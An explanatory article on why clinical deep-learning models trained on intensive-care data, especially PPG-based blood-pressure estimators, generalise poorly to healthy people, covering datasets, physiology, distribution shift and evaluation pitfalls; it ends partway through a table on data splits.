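# Generalisation of clinical deep-learning models from intensive-care patients to ambulatory and healthy people

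## Why medical models are trained on intensive-care data

A clinical deep-learning model is a neural network that uses a patient's signals and records to estimate, for example, their blood pressure, heart rhythm or risk of dying in hospital. It learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. For many of these models, the examples come mainly from patients in intensive care units (ICUs), which treat people whose organs are failing or may soon fail. Developers have proposed using some of these models in outpatient clinics, on smartwatches and for healthy people.

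Generalisation is how well a machine-learning model works on cases outside its training data. Moving a model out of the ICU is hard because the people who supplied the data (the source population) differ from the people who will use the model (the target population) in their bodies, their sensors and how often they are ill. Developers still start with ICU data, mostly for practical reasons.

### What an ICU monitor records

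A bedside monitor receives several signals at once. The electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The photoplethysmogram (PPG) is an optical recording of blood volume in the skin, taken with a finger clip in an ICU or at the wrist by a smartwatch. An arterial line, a thin catheter inside an artery, measures blood pressure at every heartbeat. Monitors usually measure breathing by impedance pneumography, which tracks how the chest's electrical resistance changes as the lungs fill. *MIMIC PERform Datasets*, a set of recordings from critically ill patients, includes this kind of breathing signal alongside ECG and PPG.

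*MIMIC-III Waveform Database* (Moody, Moody and colleagues, 2020) describes a Boston archive in which nearly every recording has an ECG, and many also have arterial pressure, PPG and breathing. The archive holds up to eight simultaneous waveforms, sampled 125 times per second, and a separate stream of numbers such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, recorded once a second or once a minute. The signals in each recording depend on what the ICU staff chose to monitor.

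Blood chemistry, drugs and diagnoses are stored separately from waveforms, in the electronic patient record. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) count 158 kinds of laboratory measurement in their database, described in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*. According to PhysioNet, the public archive that distributes many of these databases, researchers want patient records linked to waveforms because disease and treatment both alter a waveform, and the waveform alone does not show which caused the change.

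### From a signal or a record to a prediction

Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff (2025), in *Generalizable deep learning for photoplethysmography-based blood pressure estimation*, trained networks to estimate systolic pressure (the peak of each beat) and diastolic pressure (the low point between beats) from ten seconds of photoplethysmography (PPG) data. At 125 samples per second, ten seconds make 1,250 input values. A convolutional network slides short filters, which are small sets of adjustable weights, along those values. Each filter gives a large output where the waveform has a particular shape, such as a steep upstroke. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones and so respond to longer patterns. The network then averages over time, so it also accepts recordings of only 2.1 seconds, and two output nodes give the pressures in millimetres of mercury (mmHg).

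During training, software compares the two outputs with the arterial-line values, squares the differences and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce their average. Moulaeifard and colleagues ran through their data 50 times and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. This procedure does not require the network to use physiology, so the network can rely on any feature that correlates with blood pressure in the source patients. Potail, Manjunatha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG* that large networks may fit quirks of the dataset or even the identity of its subjects.

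A patient record needs more preparation. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (Yèche, Kuznetsova et al., 2021) describes the steps for HiRID, a database from an ICU in Bern. The raw record is a long table in which each row holds one measurement of one variable at one time.

1. Software removes physiologically impossible values and gives each variable its own column.
2. It lays a five-minute grid over the stay and enters the last value from each interval, or leaves the cell empty.
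3. It fills gaps with the patient's most recent earlier value and scales the variables to comparable ranges.
4. The network takes in the history up to that moment and puts out, every five minutes, a probability such as that of circulatory failure within the next 12 hours.

Because no instrument measures circulatory failure, Yèche and colleagues define it as blood lactate above 2 mmol/l together with either a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg or treatment with any drug that acts on the blood vessels or heart. The label the model learns to predict therefore depends partly on which drugs doctors chose to give. It also requires regular lactate tests, which healthy people do not have.

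### Why the ICU supplies so much of the data

Training a model requires a reference standard, the measurement or diagnosis that researchers take as the truth. For blood pressure, an arterial line (a catheter in an artery) provides this reference at every beat, or about 100,000 times a day at 70 beats a minute. An inflatable cuff gives one reading per inflation. But Potail and colleagues point out that doctors use arterial lines only in critically ill, anaesthetised or surgical patients. Inserting one in a healthy person just to collect training data is rarely justifiable.

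Even during surgery, many patients have no arterial line. *Causal Effect and Personalization of Intraoperative Hypotension Burden* began with the 6,388 operations in VitalDB, a Korean surgical database, and excluded children and patients without general anaesthesia. Of the remaining 5,989 cases, 2,578 (43%) had no annotated arterial line. For *PulseDB*, Wang, Mohseni and colleagues (2023) found usable stretches of simultaneous ECG, PPG and arterial pressure in 4,941 of 22,317 Boston ICU records and 3,458 of the VitalDB records. The people with the best reference measurement are therefore a selected group of hospital patients, presumably those who are sicker or having bigger operations.

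The scarcity is worst for blood pressure. Heart-rhythm labels are easier to get because they need only an ECG, which outpatients can wear, and someone to read it. *From PhysioNet to foundation models* (Clifford, 2026) dates the first open-access health database to 1980. That database consisted of 48 half-hour recordings from portable heart monitors.

Hospital recordings are also cheap to collect because care produces them anyway. Moody and colleagues captured waveforms largely automatically from every monitor in certain ICUs. Two review boards waived the requirement for individual consent because the project did not affect treatment and the team removed identifying information. The resulting data are public. By June 2025, according to Clifford, PhysioNet offered more than 15 terabytes in 215 open databases, and over 150 more databases to researchers who obtain credentials.

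The best count of the datasets used in research on measuring blood pressure without a cuff comes from Cisnal, Podder and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 86 studies in *Towards trustworthy AI-driven cuffless blood pressure monitoring*. The MIMIC databases, which include the Boston archive, appeared in 31. A repackaged extract of MIMIC appeared in 8 and VitalDB in 5, while PPG-BP and Aurora-BP, which come from outside intensive care, appeared in 2 each. Roughly half the studies therefore used hospital monitoring data. In most of the others, researchers recorded their own volunteers, often a few dozen people, with a cuff as the reference. Cisnal and colleagues found only one such team that had released its data.

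Kallout, Lamer and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of Open Access Databases to Intensive Care Medicine Research*, counted 1,307 clinical studies up to August 2022, of which 905 used MIMIC-III, 196 used eICU and none used HiRID. ICU research therefore relies heavily on MIMIC-III, whose data come from a single hospital in Boston. The search covered only ICU databases, so the counts do not measure how much medical machine learning relies on data from ICU patients.

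### The main hospital datasets

Lee, Park and colleagues built VitalDB from data from ten operating rooms (*VitalDB, a high-fidelity multi-parameter vital signs database in surgical patients*, 2022). Although it is strictly a surgical dataset, it belongs with the ICU databases because its patients were monitored with the same finger clips and arterial lines, and because PulseDB combines surgical and ICU patients.

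| Dataset | Setting | Size | Reference standard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III waveforms | Adult and neonatal ICUs, Boston | About 30,000 patients, 67,830 recordings | Arterial line, where staff placed one | Moody and colleagues |
| VitalDB | Non-cardiac surgery, Seoul, 2016–2017 | 6,388 operations on 6,090 patients | Arterial line in some of the cases | Lee and colleagues |
| PulseDB | Selection from the two above | 5,361 people, 5,245,454 ten-second segments | Arterial line in every segment | Wang and colleagues |
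| UCI set | Selection from MIMIC-II, an earlier ICU release | Number of people unknown | Arterial line | Wang and colleagues |
| eICU | 335 units in 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | 139,367 patients, 200,859 unit stays | Charted diagnoses and outcomes, such as death | Pollard and colleagues |
| HiRID | One ICU department, Bern, 2008–2016 | Over 33,000 admissions, 712 variables | Outcomes, and rules applied to the measurements | Yèche and colleagues |

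Neither MIMIC-III nor VitalDB began as a laboratory recording, and both have limitations as a result. In the MIMIC-III waveforms, the delay between signals is unknown, can change during a recording and may reach half a second, so Moody and colleagues caution against measuring how long a pulse takes to travel from heart to finger. VitalDB has cleaner timing, but 95% of its cases had general anaesthesia, and Lee and colleagues warn that using data from one hospital with only Asian patients risks overfitting (a model that fits its training data too closely to work elsewhere).

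To build PulseDB, Wang and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second segments and discarded any with a flat or saturated signal, a poorly shaped PPG, or a correlation below 0.9 between the PPG and the arterial waveform after alignment. This gives a model clean data to learn from, but none of the poor signals that a loose watch produces.

It is unclear how many patients the UCI set contains. *A Shallow U-Net Architecture for Reliably Predicting Blood Pressure (BP)* describes it as 12,000 recordings from 942 patients, but Wang and colleagues found other studies that gave 4,254 or 12,000 people. The files have no patient identifiers that could settle the number, so nobody can guarantee that the people in a test set were absent from training. The UCI set may also share patients with PulseDB, because the MIMIC-III waveform archive absorbed the MIMIC-II recordings. Moulaeifard and colleagues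 nevertheless use the UCI set as an outside test for models trained on PulseDB.

eICU has no such overlap with MIMIC-III, since the Boston hospital does not take part in the eICU programme. HiRID's attraction is its time resolution, with most vital signs recorded every two minutes.

### Datasets from outside intensive care

Three smaller datasets are repeatedly used to test whether a blood-pressure model works beyond the ICU. PPG-BP covers 219 hospital patients aged 20 to 89. Each has three fingertip recordings of 2.1 seconds and a cuff reading, taken while seated in a clinical room. Moulaeifard and colleagues describe all of them as having cardiovascular conditions, while Cisnal and colleagues say only that the group includes people with hypertension and diabetes. Their mean age is 57, close to the mean of 61 for the MIMIC patients in PulseDB.

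Of the three datasets, BCG is the closest to a healthy sample. Its 40 participants are mostly healthy, with a mean age of 34, but only about four hours of signal remain after processing. Forty people are too few to represent healthy adults in general, let alone the rare ones with very high or very low blood pressure.

The Aurora-BP dataset is closest to ordinary life. More than 1,000 people wore wrist devices, and the researchers took reference readings in the laboratory and with a portable cuff over 24 hours. Its participants include hypertensive and healthy adults. Several of the "non-ICU" test sets in this field therefore do not consist of healthy people, and a good result on PPG-BP is weak evidence that a model will work for a healthy 30-year-old.

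### How researchers test and score a model

Internal validation tests a model on held-out data from the source it was trained on. Yèche and colleagues, for example, randomly assigned 70% of the HiRID patients to training and kept 15% for the final test. External validation tests a model on people from a different source. *Beyond static risk scores* used both, training models on MIMIC-IV, the newer Boston database, and testing them on other MIMIC-IV patients and then on eICU. The eICU test is external, but everyone in it was still in intensive care.

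For yes-or-no outcomes the usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It measures discrimination, and equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best network of Yèche and colleagues reached 0.908 for death in the ICU: given one patient who died and one who survived, it put the right one higher about 91 times in 100. (Boosted decision trees, an older method, reached 0.905 with hand-made features.)

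For quantities such as blood pressure the common score is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error regardless of sign:

MAE = (1/n) × Σ |prediction − reference|

If a model predicts blood pressures of 130 and 118 mmHg when the reference values are 120 and 122, its errors are 10 and 4 mmHg and its mean absolute error (MAE) is 7 mmHg. An MAE is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the ICU recordings used in *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram* (Moulaeifard, Aston and colleagues, 2026), predicting the median systolic pressure for everyone gives an MAE of 19.06 mmHg. The same method would give a lower MAE in a group whose pressures vary less.

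Statistical calibration, one of two unrelated meanings of "calibration" in this literature, is agreement between predicted and observed values. For example, of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should have the event. AUROC does not detect poor calibration because it depends only on how patients are ranked, and halving every predicted risk leaves the ranking unchanged. Studies often omit the calibration check. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* found a formal report of it in 3 of 10 studies, though this is a small sample from one children's database.

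Personal calibration means adjusting a device to one user with that user's own reference readings. If a watch shows 125 mmHg when a cuff shows 135, the simplest method is to add 10 to every later watch reading. In PulseDB's "calibration-based" test, the model is calibrated during training, because the training set includes other segments, with arterial-line values, from every person in the test set. The "calibration-free" test uses only people who are not in the training set. Wang and colleagues observe that most studies had reported calibration-based results, which leaves their models' accuracy on new people unknown.

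## What changes between an ICU patient and a healthy person

When a model trained on ICU patients is used on healthy people, the inputs, such as PPG waveforms, and the labels, such as blood pressures, both differ from those in the training data. Illness, treatment and equipment can alter the inputs, the labels, or the relationship between them. A change in the relationship tends to harm performance more than a change in the inputs or labels alone, because the relationship is what the network learned.

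### Age, disease and heart rhythm

*hDOS*, a test of an optical device for monitoring tissue, compared 100 patients from a general ICU with 37 healthy volunteers. The patients' median age was 66, against 28 for the volunteers. Their median heart rate was higher (78 against 64 beats a minute) and their mean arterial pressure was lower (median 80 against 87 mmHg). Blood pressure normally rises with age, so the patients' lower pressure was presumably due to illness and treatment. Because the groups differed so much in age, the comparison cannot separate the effects of age from those of disease.

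Blood-pressure models are trained on similarly old and ill patients. *Demographic subgroup-aware analysis of blood pressure predictive models* (Kolawole, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 2,315 adults in MIMIC-III who had both PPG and arterial-line recordings. About 49% were aged 66 to 89, and only 40 were aged 18 to 25. Hypertension affected 47%, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) 29%, heart failure 27%, acute respiratory failure 26% and severe sepsis 17%.

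Age reaches the input mainly through stiff arteries. Each heartbeat sends a pressure wave down the arteries, and part of it reflects back from branches and narrow vessels. The speed of the wave follows the Moens–Korteweg equation:

wave speed = √(E × h / (2 × r × ρ))

Here E is the stiffness of the wall material, h the wall's thickness, r the artery's radius and ρ the density of blood. Charlton, Paliakaite and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing hemodynamics from the photoplethysmogram to gain insights into vascular age*, report that the pulse wave travels through the aorta at about 6 metres per second in young adults and 10 in elderly ones. A wave that reflects 40 cm from the heart would return after 133 milliseconds in a young person and 80 in an old one. The late reflection in a young person produces a separate bump on the falling side of the pulse, after a small dip called the dicrotic notch.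 In an old person the reflection merges with the main peak, and the notch and bump fade.

The shape of the PPG pulse changes with age even in healthy people. Choi and Park (2022), in *Variations in the Second Derivative of a Photoplethysmogram with Age*, measured 300 healthy Koreans and found that an ageing index, computed from the curvature of the pulse, rose by 0.0162 per year of age. At that rate, the index rises by 0.62 between the ages of 28 and 66, from an average of about −0.69 at 28.

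Age also changes the label. Diastolic pressure tends to fall after about age 50 to 55, which widens the pulse pressure (the gap between systolic and diastolic pressure). According to *Applied physiology at the bedside* (Bertrand, Goury and colleagues, 2025), a pulse pressure of 40 mmHg in an older patient can indicate that the heart pumps little blood per beat, while the same figure is harder to interpret in a younger patient. A faster heart rate leaves less time for pressure to fall between beats, so it can raise diastolic pressure even when the vessels are no tighter.

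In atrial fibrillation the time between beats varies, so the heart fills by different amounts and successive pulses differ in height. A blood-pressure model then has only one label for a segment of unequal beats. For a model that detects heart rhythm, atrial fibrillation is the label, and it is far rarer in healthy young people than in the patients counted above, 29% of whom had it.

### How a vasopressor changes the pulse

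Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors use them, most often norepinephrine, to treat shock, in which the circulation fails to supply the organs. The effect reaches the PPG in several steps:

1. The drug binds to receptors on the muscle in vessel walls, and the muscle contracts.
2. Small arteries narrow and resist blood flow more. Mean pressure is roughly cardiac output (the blood pumped per minute) times resistance, so it rises unless output falls enough to cancel the effect.
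3. Higher pressure stretches the large arteries, which shifts the load from elastic fibres to much stiffer collagen. Pulse waves travel faster, and constriction also moves the points of reflection closer to the heart.
4. Reflected waves return earlier and overlap more with the main peak. The notch fades and the shoulder of the pulse rises.

Finnegan, Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *Features from the photoplethysmogram and the electrocardiogram*, recorded this sequence in healthy volunteers (median age 28) given the vasopressor phenylephrine. The team raised the dose every minute for ten minutes, held it for six and then stopped the infusion. Among the 26 people with usable data, systolic pressure rose by a median of 20 mmHg at the peak. In a typical participant, the notch disappeared and a second hump grew taller than the original peak. The team notes that ageing arteries produce similar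 changes.

A model that receives only the waveform can have trouble distinguishing drug-induced arterial tension from structural stiffness, because both speed up the reflected wave. A 28-year-old on phenylephrine with a systolic pressure of 140 mmHg might produce much the same pulse as an untreated 70-year-old with stiff arteries and a systolic pressure of 120 mmHg.

Cardiac output adds another ambiguity. Suppose two people have equally constricted vessels, with a resistance of 18 mmHg per litre per minute. A healthy heart pumping 5 litres a minute gives a mean pressure of 90 mmHg, and a failing heart pumping 3.6 litres gives 65. Pulse height might help to tell them apart, but breathing and the sensor's pressure on the skin also change it, so Finnegan and colleagues scaled every pulse to the same height. What remains is mostly the shape, which depends heavily on the vessels. (A weak heartbeat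 also alters the upstroke, so a real match would be less exact than this example.)

Dosing decisions also affect how signs of constriction relate to blood pressure in the ICU. Doctors increase norepinephrine when pressure is too low, commonly aiming for a mean of at least 65 mmHg in septic shock. A higher dose raises an individual patient's pressure, but the patients on high doses are often those whose pressure is hardest to maintain. A network trained on ICU patients could therefore learn to associate signs of constriction with low pressure, even though the same signs accompanied high pressure in the phenylephrine volunteers.

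Studies of ICU patients disagree on how vasopressors affect the PPG. In *Pulse Waveform Changes During Vasopressor Therapy Assessed Using Remote Photoplethysmography*, Klibus, Serova and colleagues (2026) filmed the palms of three patients in septic shock. In one patient, mean pressure rose from 68 to 87 mmHg during treatment, while the notch measure fell by 11% and the diastolic wave by 27%. *Journal of Clinical Monitoring and Computing end of year summary 2019* describes work by Tusman and colleagues on 15 cardiac-surgery patients, in which constricted vessels and high pressure went with a high notch, close to the peak. It is hard to say which pattern is typical, because the three septic patients also received large volumes of fluid and the two teams measured the notch differently.

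The perfusion index, the ratio of the pulsing part of the PPG to its steady part, is no more consistent. It rose in all three of Klibus and colleagues' patients. *Peripheral perfusion index of pulse oximetry in adult patients* cites one study in which it fell with norepinephrine and another in which mean pressure changed significantly but the index did not change consistently. One plausible reason is that the drug tightens the vessels in the hand while the higher pressure pushes more blood through them, and the balance between these effects differs between patients.

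Even healthy people differ in how their pulse waveform changes with blood pressure. In Finnegan and colleagues' data, the relationship was fairly consistent within each person. Within individuals, 21 waveform features had a median correlation above 0.5 with the change in systolic pressure, but only one feature had a correlation above 0.5 across the group.

### Sedation and mechanical ventilation

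When a healthy person's blood pressure drops, reflexes speed up the heart and tighten the vessels. Sedation and septic shock can impair these reflexes, so heart rate and pressure may no longer move together as they usually do. Drugs can also reverse the pattern seen in exercise. *Pulse arrival time as a surrogate of blood pressure* shows heart rate falling as phenylephrine raises pressure, whereas exercise raises both. A model trained on drug-induced changes could therefore get the direction of this relationship wrong in someone climbing stairs.

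A ventilator pushes air into the lungs and raises the pressure in the chest, while a person breathing unaided lowers chest pressure to draw air in. Chest pressure affects how much blood returns to the heart, so a ventilated patient's pulse grows and shrinks in time with the machine. Doctors use the size of these swings to predict whether giving fluid will make the heart pump more blood. According to Bertrand and colleagues, this prediction is undermined by breaths smaller than 8 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, an irregular heartbeat, or any breathing effort by the patient. A healthy person makes that effort with every breath, so a network that relied on these swings in the ICU would receive a different signal at home.

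### Finger clips, watches and movement

A finger clip shines light through the fingertip. The wrist is too thick for that, so a watch places its light and detector on the same side and measures the light the tissue reflects. Watches often use green light, which by some estimates reaches only about 0.6 mm into the skin, as *Optical methods for cuffless blood pressure measurements* explains. That is deep enough to reach capillaries but not the larger arteries underneath.

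The measurement site affects the pulse waveform, even in the same person. *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring* summarises a study of 30 people in which the wrist pulse was wider and flatter than the finger pulse. Hartmann, Liu and colleagues (2019) recorded the pulse at six body sites in turn in 36 healthy people and found that it rose faster at the finger than at most of the other sites (*Quantitative Comparison of Photoplethysmographic Waveform Characteristics*). The dicrotic notch is often weak or missing at the wrist. A network trained on finger-clip recordings might therefore mistake a 25-year-old's wrist signal for that of someone with stiff arteries.

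Unlike a sedated patient, a healthy person wearing a watch moves around, which shifts the sensor and changes its pressure on the skin. Potail and colleagues say that temperature and nervous-system arousal can also alter the waveform without any change in blood pressure.

Posture affects pressure at the sensor. A column of blood adds about 0.78 mmHg per centimetre of height, so arterial pressure in a wrist 30 cm below the heart is roughly 23 mmHg higher than at heart level. A cuff on the upper arm, near heart height, would hardly register the difference. *Short- and long-term scaling behavior of blood pressure and pulse arrival time* gives the wrist's height relative to the heart as one reason why wrist devices slightly overestimate systolic and underestimate diastolic pressure.

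### Arterial line or cuff

The reference standard usually changes along with the patient, from an arterial line in intensive care to an arm cuff in healthy people. An arterial line transmits pressure through a fluid-filled tube, which can distort the signal. If the tube lets the signal oscillate too freely, the monitor shows too high a systolic and too low a diastolic pressure. Air bubbles, clots and kinks flatten the wave and cause the opposite errors. Systolic pressure also rises as the pulse travels from the aorta towards the hand, and more so in young people, so a line in the wrist and a cuff on the upper arm measure somewhat different pressures even when both work perfectly.

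Cuff readings also contain errors. The standard for the device that Finnegan and colleagues used allows an average error of up to 5 mmHg, with a standard deviation of up to 8 mmHg. A cuff also takes time to inflate. Weber-Boisvert, Gosselin and Sandberg (2023), in *Intensive care photoplethysmogram datasets and machine-learning for blood pressure estimation*, note that the cuff readings in PPG-BP come from the 30 seconds before the PPG recording, while an arterial line measures pressure during the same beats as the PPG. The PPG-BP participants had rested for ten minutes, which should limit the mismatch, but blood pressure would be less stable in someone who had just walked in.

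### Three types of distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers describe these changes with probabilities. Let x be the input and y the label. Their joint distribution, P(x, y), is how often each combination of input and label occurs, and there are two ways to factor it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(y | x) is the probability of a label given an input, which is what a predictive model tries to learn. P(x | y) is the reverse: how often patients with a given label produce a given input. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between source and target, and it has three basic types:

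- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. The model meets unfamiliar proportions of inputs, but each still has the same meaning.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. Shock becomes rarer, for example, but a patient in shock still produces the same signals.
- **Concept shift:** P(y | x) changes, so the same input now implies a different outcome.

The definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap, because a change in a disease's prevalence also changes the probability of disease for a given input. Suppose a pulse pattern appears in 80% of people in shock and 10% of everyone else. In an ICU where 20% of patients are in shock, someone with the pattern has a 67% chance of being in shock. If only one person in 1,000 is in shock, the chance falls to 0.8%. Bayes' rule gives the new figure from the new prevalence, so this is still label shift. The term "concept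 shift" is more useful when reserved for changes that prevalence alone cannot explain.

| Change from ICU to healthy use | What reaches the model | Likely type of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, more elastic arteries | Later reflections, clearer notch | Covariate, plus concept if age is missing from the input |
| Slower heart rate | Longer pulses | Mainly covariate |
| Less atrial fibrillation | More regular beats | Covariate for blood pressure, label for rhythm detection |
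| Less shock and sepsis | Fewer positive cases | Label, plus concept if cases are also milder |
| No vasopressors | Constriction no longer marks treated shock | Covariate and concept |
| No sedation | Working reflexes, more movement | Covariate and concept |
| No ventilator | Pulse swings follow natural breathing | Covariate, plus concept for predicting response to fluid |
| Watch in place of finger clip | Flatter pulse from the same heart | Covariate and concept |
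| Movement and changing posture | Distorted pulse, altered local pressure | Covariate and concept |
| Cuff in place of arterial line | Different measurement of the label | Concept, often with label shift |

Many rows list concept shift because a short PPG recording leaves out so much. Let z be something the model does not receive, such as whether the patient is on a vasopressor. Then:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z | x), summed over the possible values of z

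For example, a constricted-looking pulse might go with an average mean pressure of 70 mmHg in people on the drug and 100 mmHg in people not taking it. If 60% of the ICU patients with this pulse are on the drug, the best single estimate for them is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82 mmHg. Healthy people with this pulse don't take the drug and average 100 mmHg, so the ICU-trained model's estimate is 18 mmHg too low for them. The error comes from the change in the proportion of people treated, since the physiology of each group is unchanged.

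Adding drug dose, age and sensor type to the input can turn some concept shift into covariate shift. This helps only if the source data include people like the new user. Kolawole and colleagues had only 40 patients under 26, all in intensive care. They also discarded recordings with a median heart rate below 50 beats a minute, so their training data include no examples of an athlete with a resting rate of 45.

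The move to healthy people usually combines all three types. Compared with a sedated 66-year-old on norepinephrine, a healthy 28-year-old with a smartwatch produces different waveforms, is much less likely to be in shock, and has a different relationship between pulse and blood pressure. Weber-Boisvert and colleagues found a waveform feature that correlated positively with systolic pressure in the ICU data and negatively in PPG-BP, though the two datasets also differ in their sensors and reference standards.

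### How admission to the ICU distorts associations

People enter intensive care because they are seriously ill. This selection can create associations that do not exist in the general population, or reverse ones that do. Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's bias when the selection happens through hospital admission.

In an invented town of 10,000 people, 2,000 have heart disease. A serious infection affects 10% of them and 5% of the other 8,000. Either condition can lead to intensive care, and having both makes it more likely.

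| Group | People in town | Chance of admission | People in ICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and infection | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Heart disease only | 1,800 | 10% | 180 |
| Infection only | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| Neither | 7,600 | 0.25% | 19 |

In the town, heart disease doubles the rate of infection. In the ICU, 100 of the 280 patients with heart disease have an infection (36%), compared with 100 of the 119 without it (84%). Patients without heart disease are usually in the ICU for another reason, which in this example is nearly always infection. A network trained on these patients would learn that signs of heart disease make infection less likely, which is true in this ICU, although in the town they make it more likely.

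Selection can produce any of the three types of shift, depending on what determines admission:

P(y | x, admitted) = P(y | x) × P(admitted | x, y) / P(admitted | x)

If admission depends only on information in x, the final two terms cancel and P(y | x) is the same inside and outside the ICU, which is called covariate shift. If admission depends only on the label y, P(x | y) stays the same instead, which is called label shift. Real admissions depend on both x and y, and on factors that neither includes, such as how ill the patient looks or whether a bed is free, so there is no reason to expect either P(y | x) or P(x | y) to stay the same.

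Doctors and researchers further select blood-pressure data inside the ICU, since doctors decide who needs an arterial line and researchers discard unsuitable recordings. Kolawole and colleagues kept only systolic pressures between 75 and 165 mmHg, which removed readings from some of the times when patients were sickest, along with any faulty readings. Internal validation cannot detect the resulting bias, because the test data were selected the same way.

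### Spectrum bias

Medical researchers noticed a related problem in diagnostic tests, called spectrum bias, decades before deep learning. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. Both vary with the severity of the disease and the patients' other conditions, although doctors often treat them as fixed properties of the test.

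Suppose an alarm detects 95% of severe infections but only 50% of mild ones. In an ICU where 80% of infections are severe, its sensitivity is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. In a clinic where 10% are severe, the same alarm has a sensitivity of 54.5%. Specificity might improve, because ICU patients without an infection often have a fast heart rate or low blood pressure for other reasons, while healthy people at rest rarely do. Specificity could fall again during exercise.

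Spectrum bias also limits how much correcting for prevalence can help. The correction assumes label shift, in which prevalence changes but P(x | y), the distribution of inputs x among people with disease status y, stays the same. If outpatients have milder disease, P(x | y) has changed too, and adjusting for lower prevalence will not recover the cases the model misses.

Comparing very sick people with very healthy ones makes almost any test look accurate. In the *hDOS* groups, three quarters of the patients were 56 or older and three quarters of the volunteers were 34 or younger. A rule that labelled everyone over 45 as an ICU patient would classify at least 75% of each group correctly without measuring illness.

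### Shortcut learning

In shortcut learning, a neural network relies on a cue that predicts the label in the source data but has no dependable connection to it elsewhere. The cue might be a ventilator's steady rhythm, which marks a patient as seriously ill, or a doctor's decision to order a particular blood test.

Weber-Boisvert and colleagues found that about 35% of pulses in the UCI set, which comes from ICU patients, had an unusual curvature near the peak, compared with 5% in PPG-BP. In the UCI set, people with these pulses had a systolic pressure 10.7 mmHg lower on average than people whose pulses had well-defined features. A model can therefore lower its error by recognising the pulse type and predicting a lower pressure. The researchers suspect that the pulses come from particular groups of patients or conditions, and suggest that drugs acting on the vessels may affect pulse shape,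 but the UCI set has no treatment records to check this. The cue has some physiological basis if the pulses reflect widened vessels, but it is purely a shortcut if they reflect something about the monitors.

Adding healthy people to the training data does not necessarily solve the problem. Finnegan and colleagues describe a study by Simjanoska and colleagues that estimated blood pressure from the ECGs of 51 people. Forty-four were healthy volunteers measured with commercial ECG sensors and cuffs, and seven were brain-injury patients measured with clinical ECG equipment and arterial lines. Finnegan and colleagues say that this mixture makes the results hard to interpret. A network trained on such data could learn to recognise the ECG equipment and output a typical pressure for the group measured with it. Such a network would score well on new recordings from the same two groups but fail on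 a healthy person recorded with the clinical equipment.

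## Estimating blood pressure from the pulse wave

Moving a model out of intensive care has been tested most directly for blood pressure, because public datasets from ICUs, clinics and laboratories all pair a PPG with a reference pressure, so researchers can train a model on one group and test it on another. The results are mostly poor, but only partly because ICU patients are ill. Estimating blood pressure from a PPG is hard in any population, and many published results make it look easier than it is.

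### What a pulse reveals about pressure

A model has to infer pressure from the shape of the pulse, which also depends on age, drugs and temperature. The same pulse shape may therefore occur at different pressures in two people, or in one person at different times.

Mehta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the challenges of blood pressure estimation via photoplethysmogram*, cut recordings into two-second windows and searched for pairs with nearly identical PPGs but clearly different systolic pressures, using a threshold of 8 mmHg. In MIMIC, 33.2% of windows had such a match within the same patient's recordings, and 15.0% had one in another patient's. In Aurora-BP, which was recorded partly in daily life, the figures were 13.9% and 16.2%. A similar search for heart rate, which a PPG measures well, found matches for at most 2.1% of windows.

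Mehta and colleagues also estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the output. Hand-designed pulse features removed about 10% of the uncertainty about systolic pressure in both datasets, compared with 87.7% for heart rate in Aurora-BP. Features learned by a small neural network removed a similar share of the uncertainty about systolic pressure, 12.9% in MIMIC and 8.7% in Aurora-BP. Both kinds of features summarise the waveform and can lose information, so a better network might extract more, and the researchers do not claim that the task is impossible. The figures are similar for ICU patients and Aurora-BP's volunteers, which suggests that much of the difficulty is not specific to intensive-care patients.

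### The error of a constant guess

Suppose a device ignores its sensor and shows everyone the average systolic pressure of their group. If pressures in the group are roughly normally distributed with standard deviation σ, its mean absolute error is:

MAE = σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × σ

This device would have an MAE of 8 mmHg in a group of healthy young adults with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, and about 18 mmHg among the MIMIC patients in PulseDB, whose standard deviation is 23 mmHg. Its error is less than half as large in the healthy group, even though it is equally useless in both.

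The MAE of a real model can mislead in the same way. If it falls from 15 mmHg in the ICU to 9 mmHg in the healthy group, the model has gone from beating the constant guess by 3 mmHg to doing 1 mmHg worse than it, despite the smaller error. A constant guess is therefore a useful minimum standard for every result below. The comparison slightly favours the guess, which uses the target group's true average, while a model trained on another group has to estimate that average.

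### Why published errors can be so low

Among the studies that Potail and colleagues compare, systolic errors fall from about 9–11 mmHg in 2017 and 2019 to about 2 mmHg in 2024 and 2025. The lowest errors come from studies that do not report using different people for training and testing. When the same person appears in both sets (subject leakage), a network can match that person's pulse wave to their usual pressure, which it cannot do for a new user.

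Mehta and colleagues measured the effect using PPG2ABP, a network that converts a PPG into a full arterial pressure waveform. Its original code cut recordings of about six minutes into ten-second windows, each overlapping the next by five seconds, and then assigned the windows to training or testing at random. Many test windows therefore shared half their signal with a training window. The team compared this split with two stricter ones:

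| How the data were split | What training and test sets share | Standard deviation of systolic error (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|
| By patient | Nothing | 23.1 |
| By recording | Patients | 16.2 |
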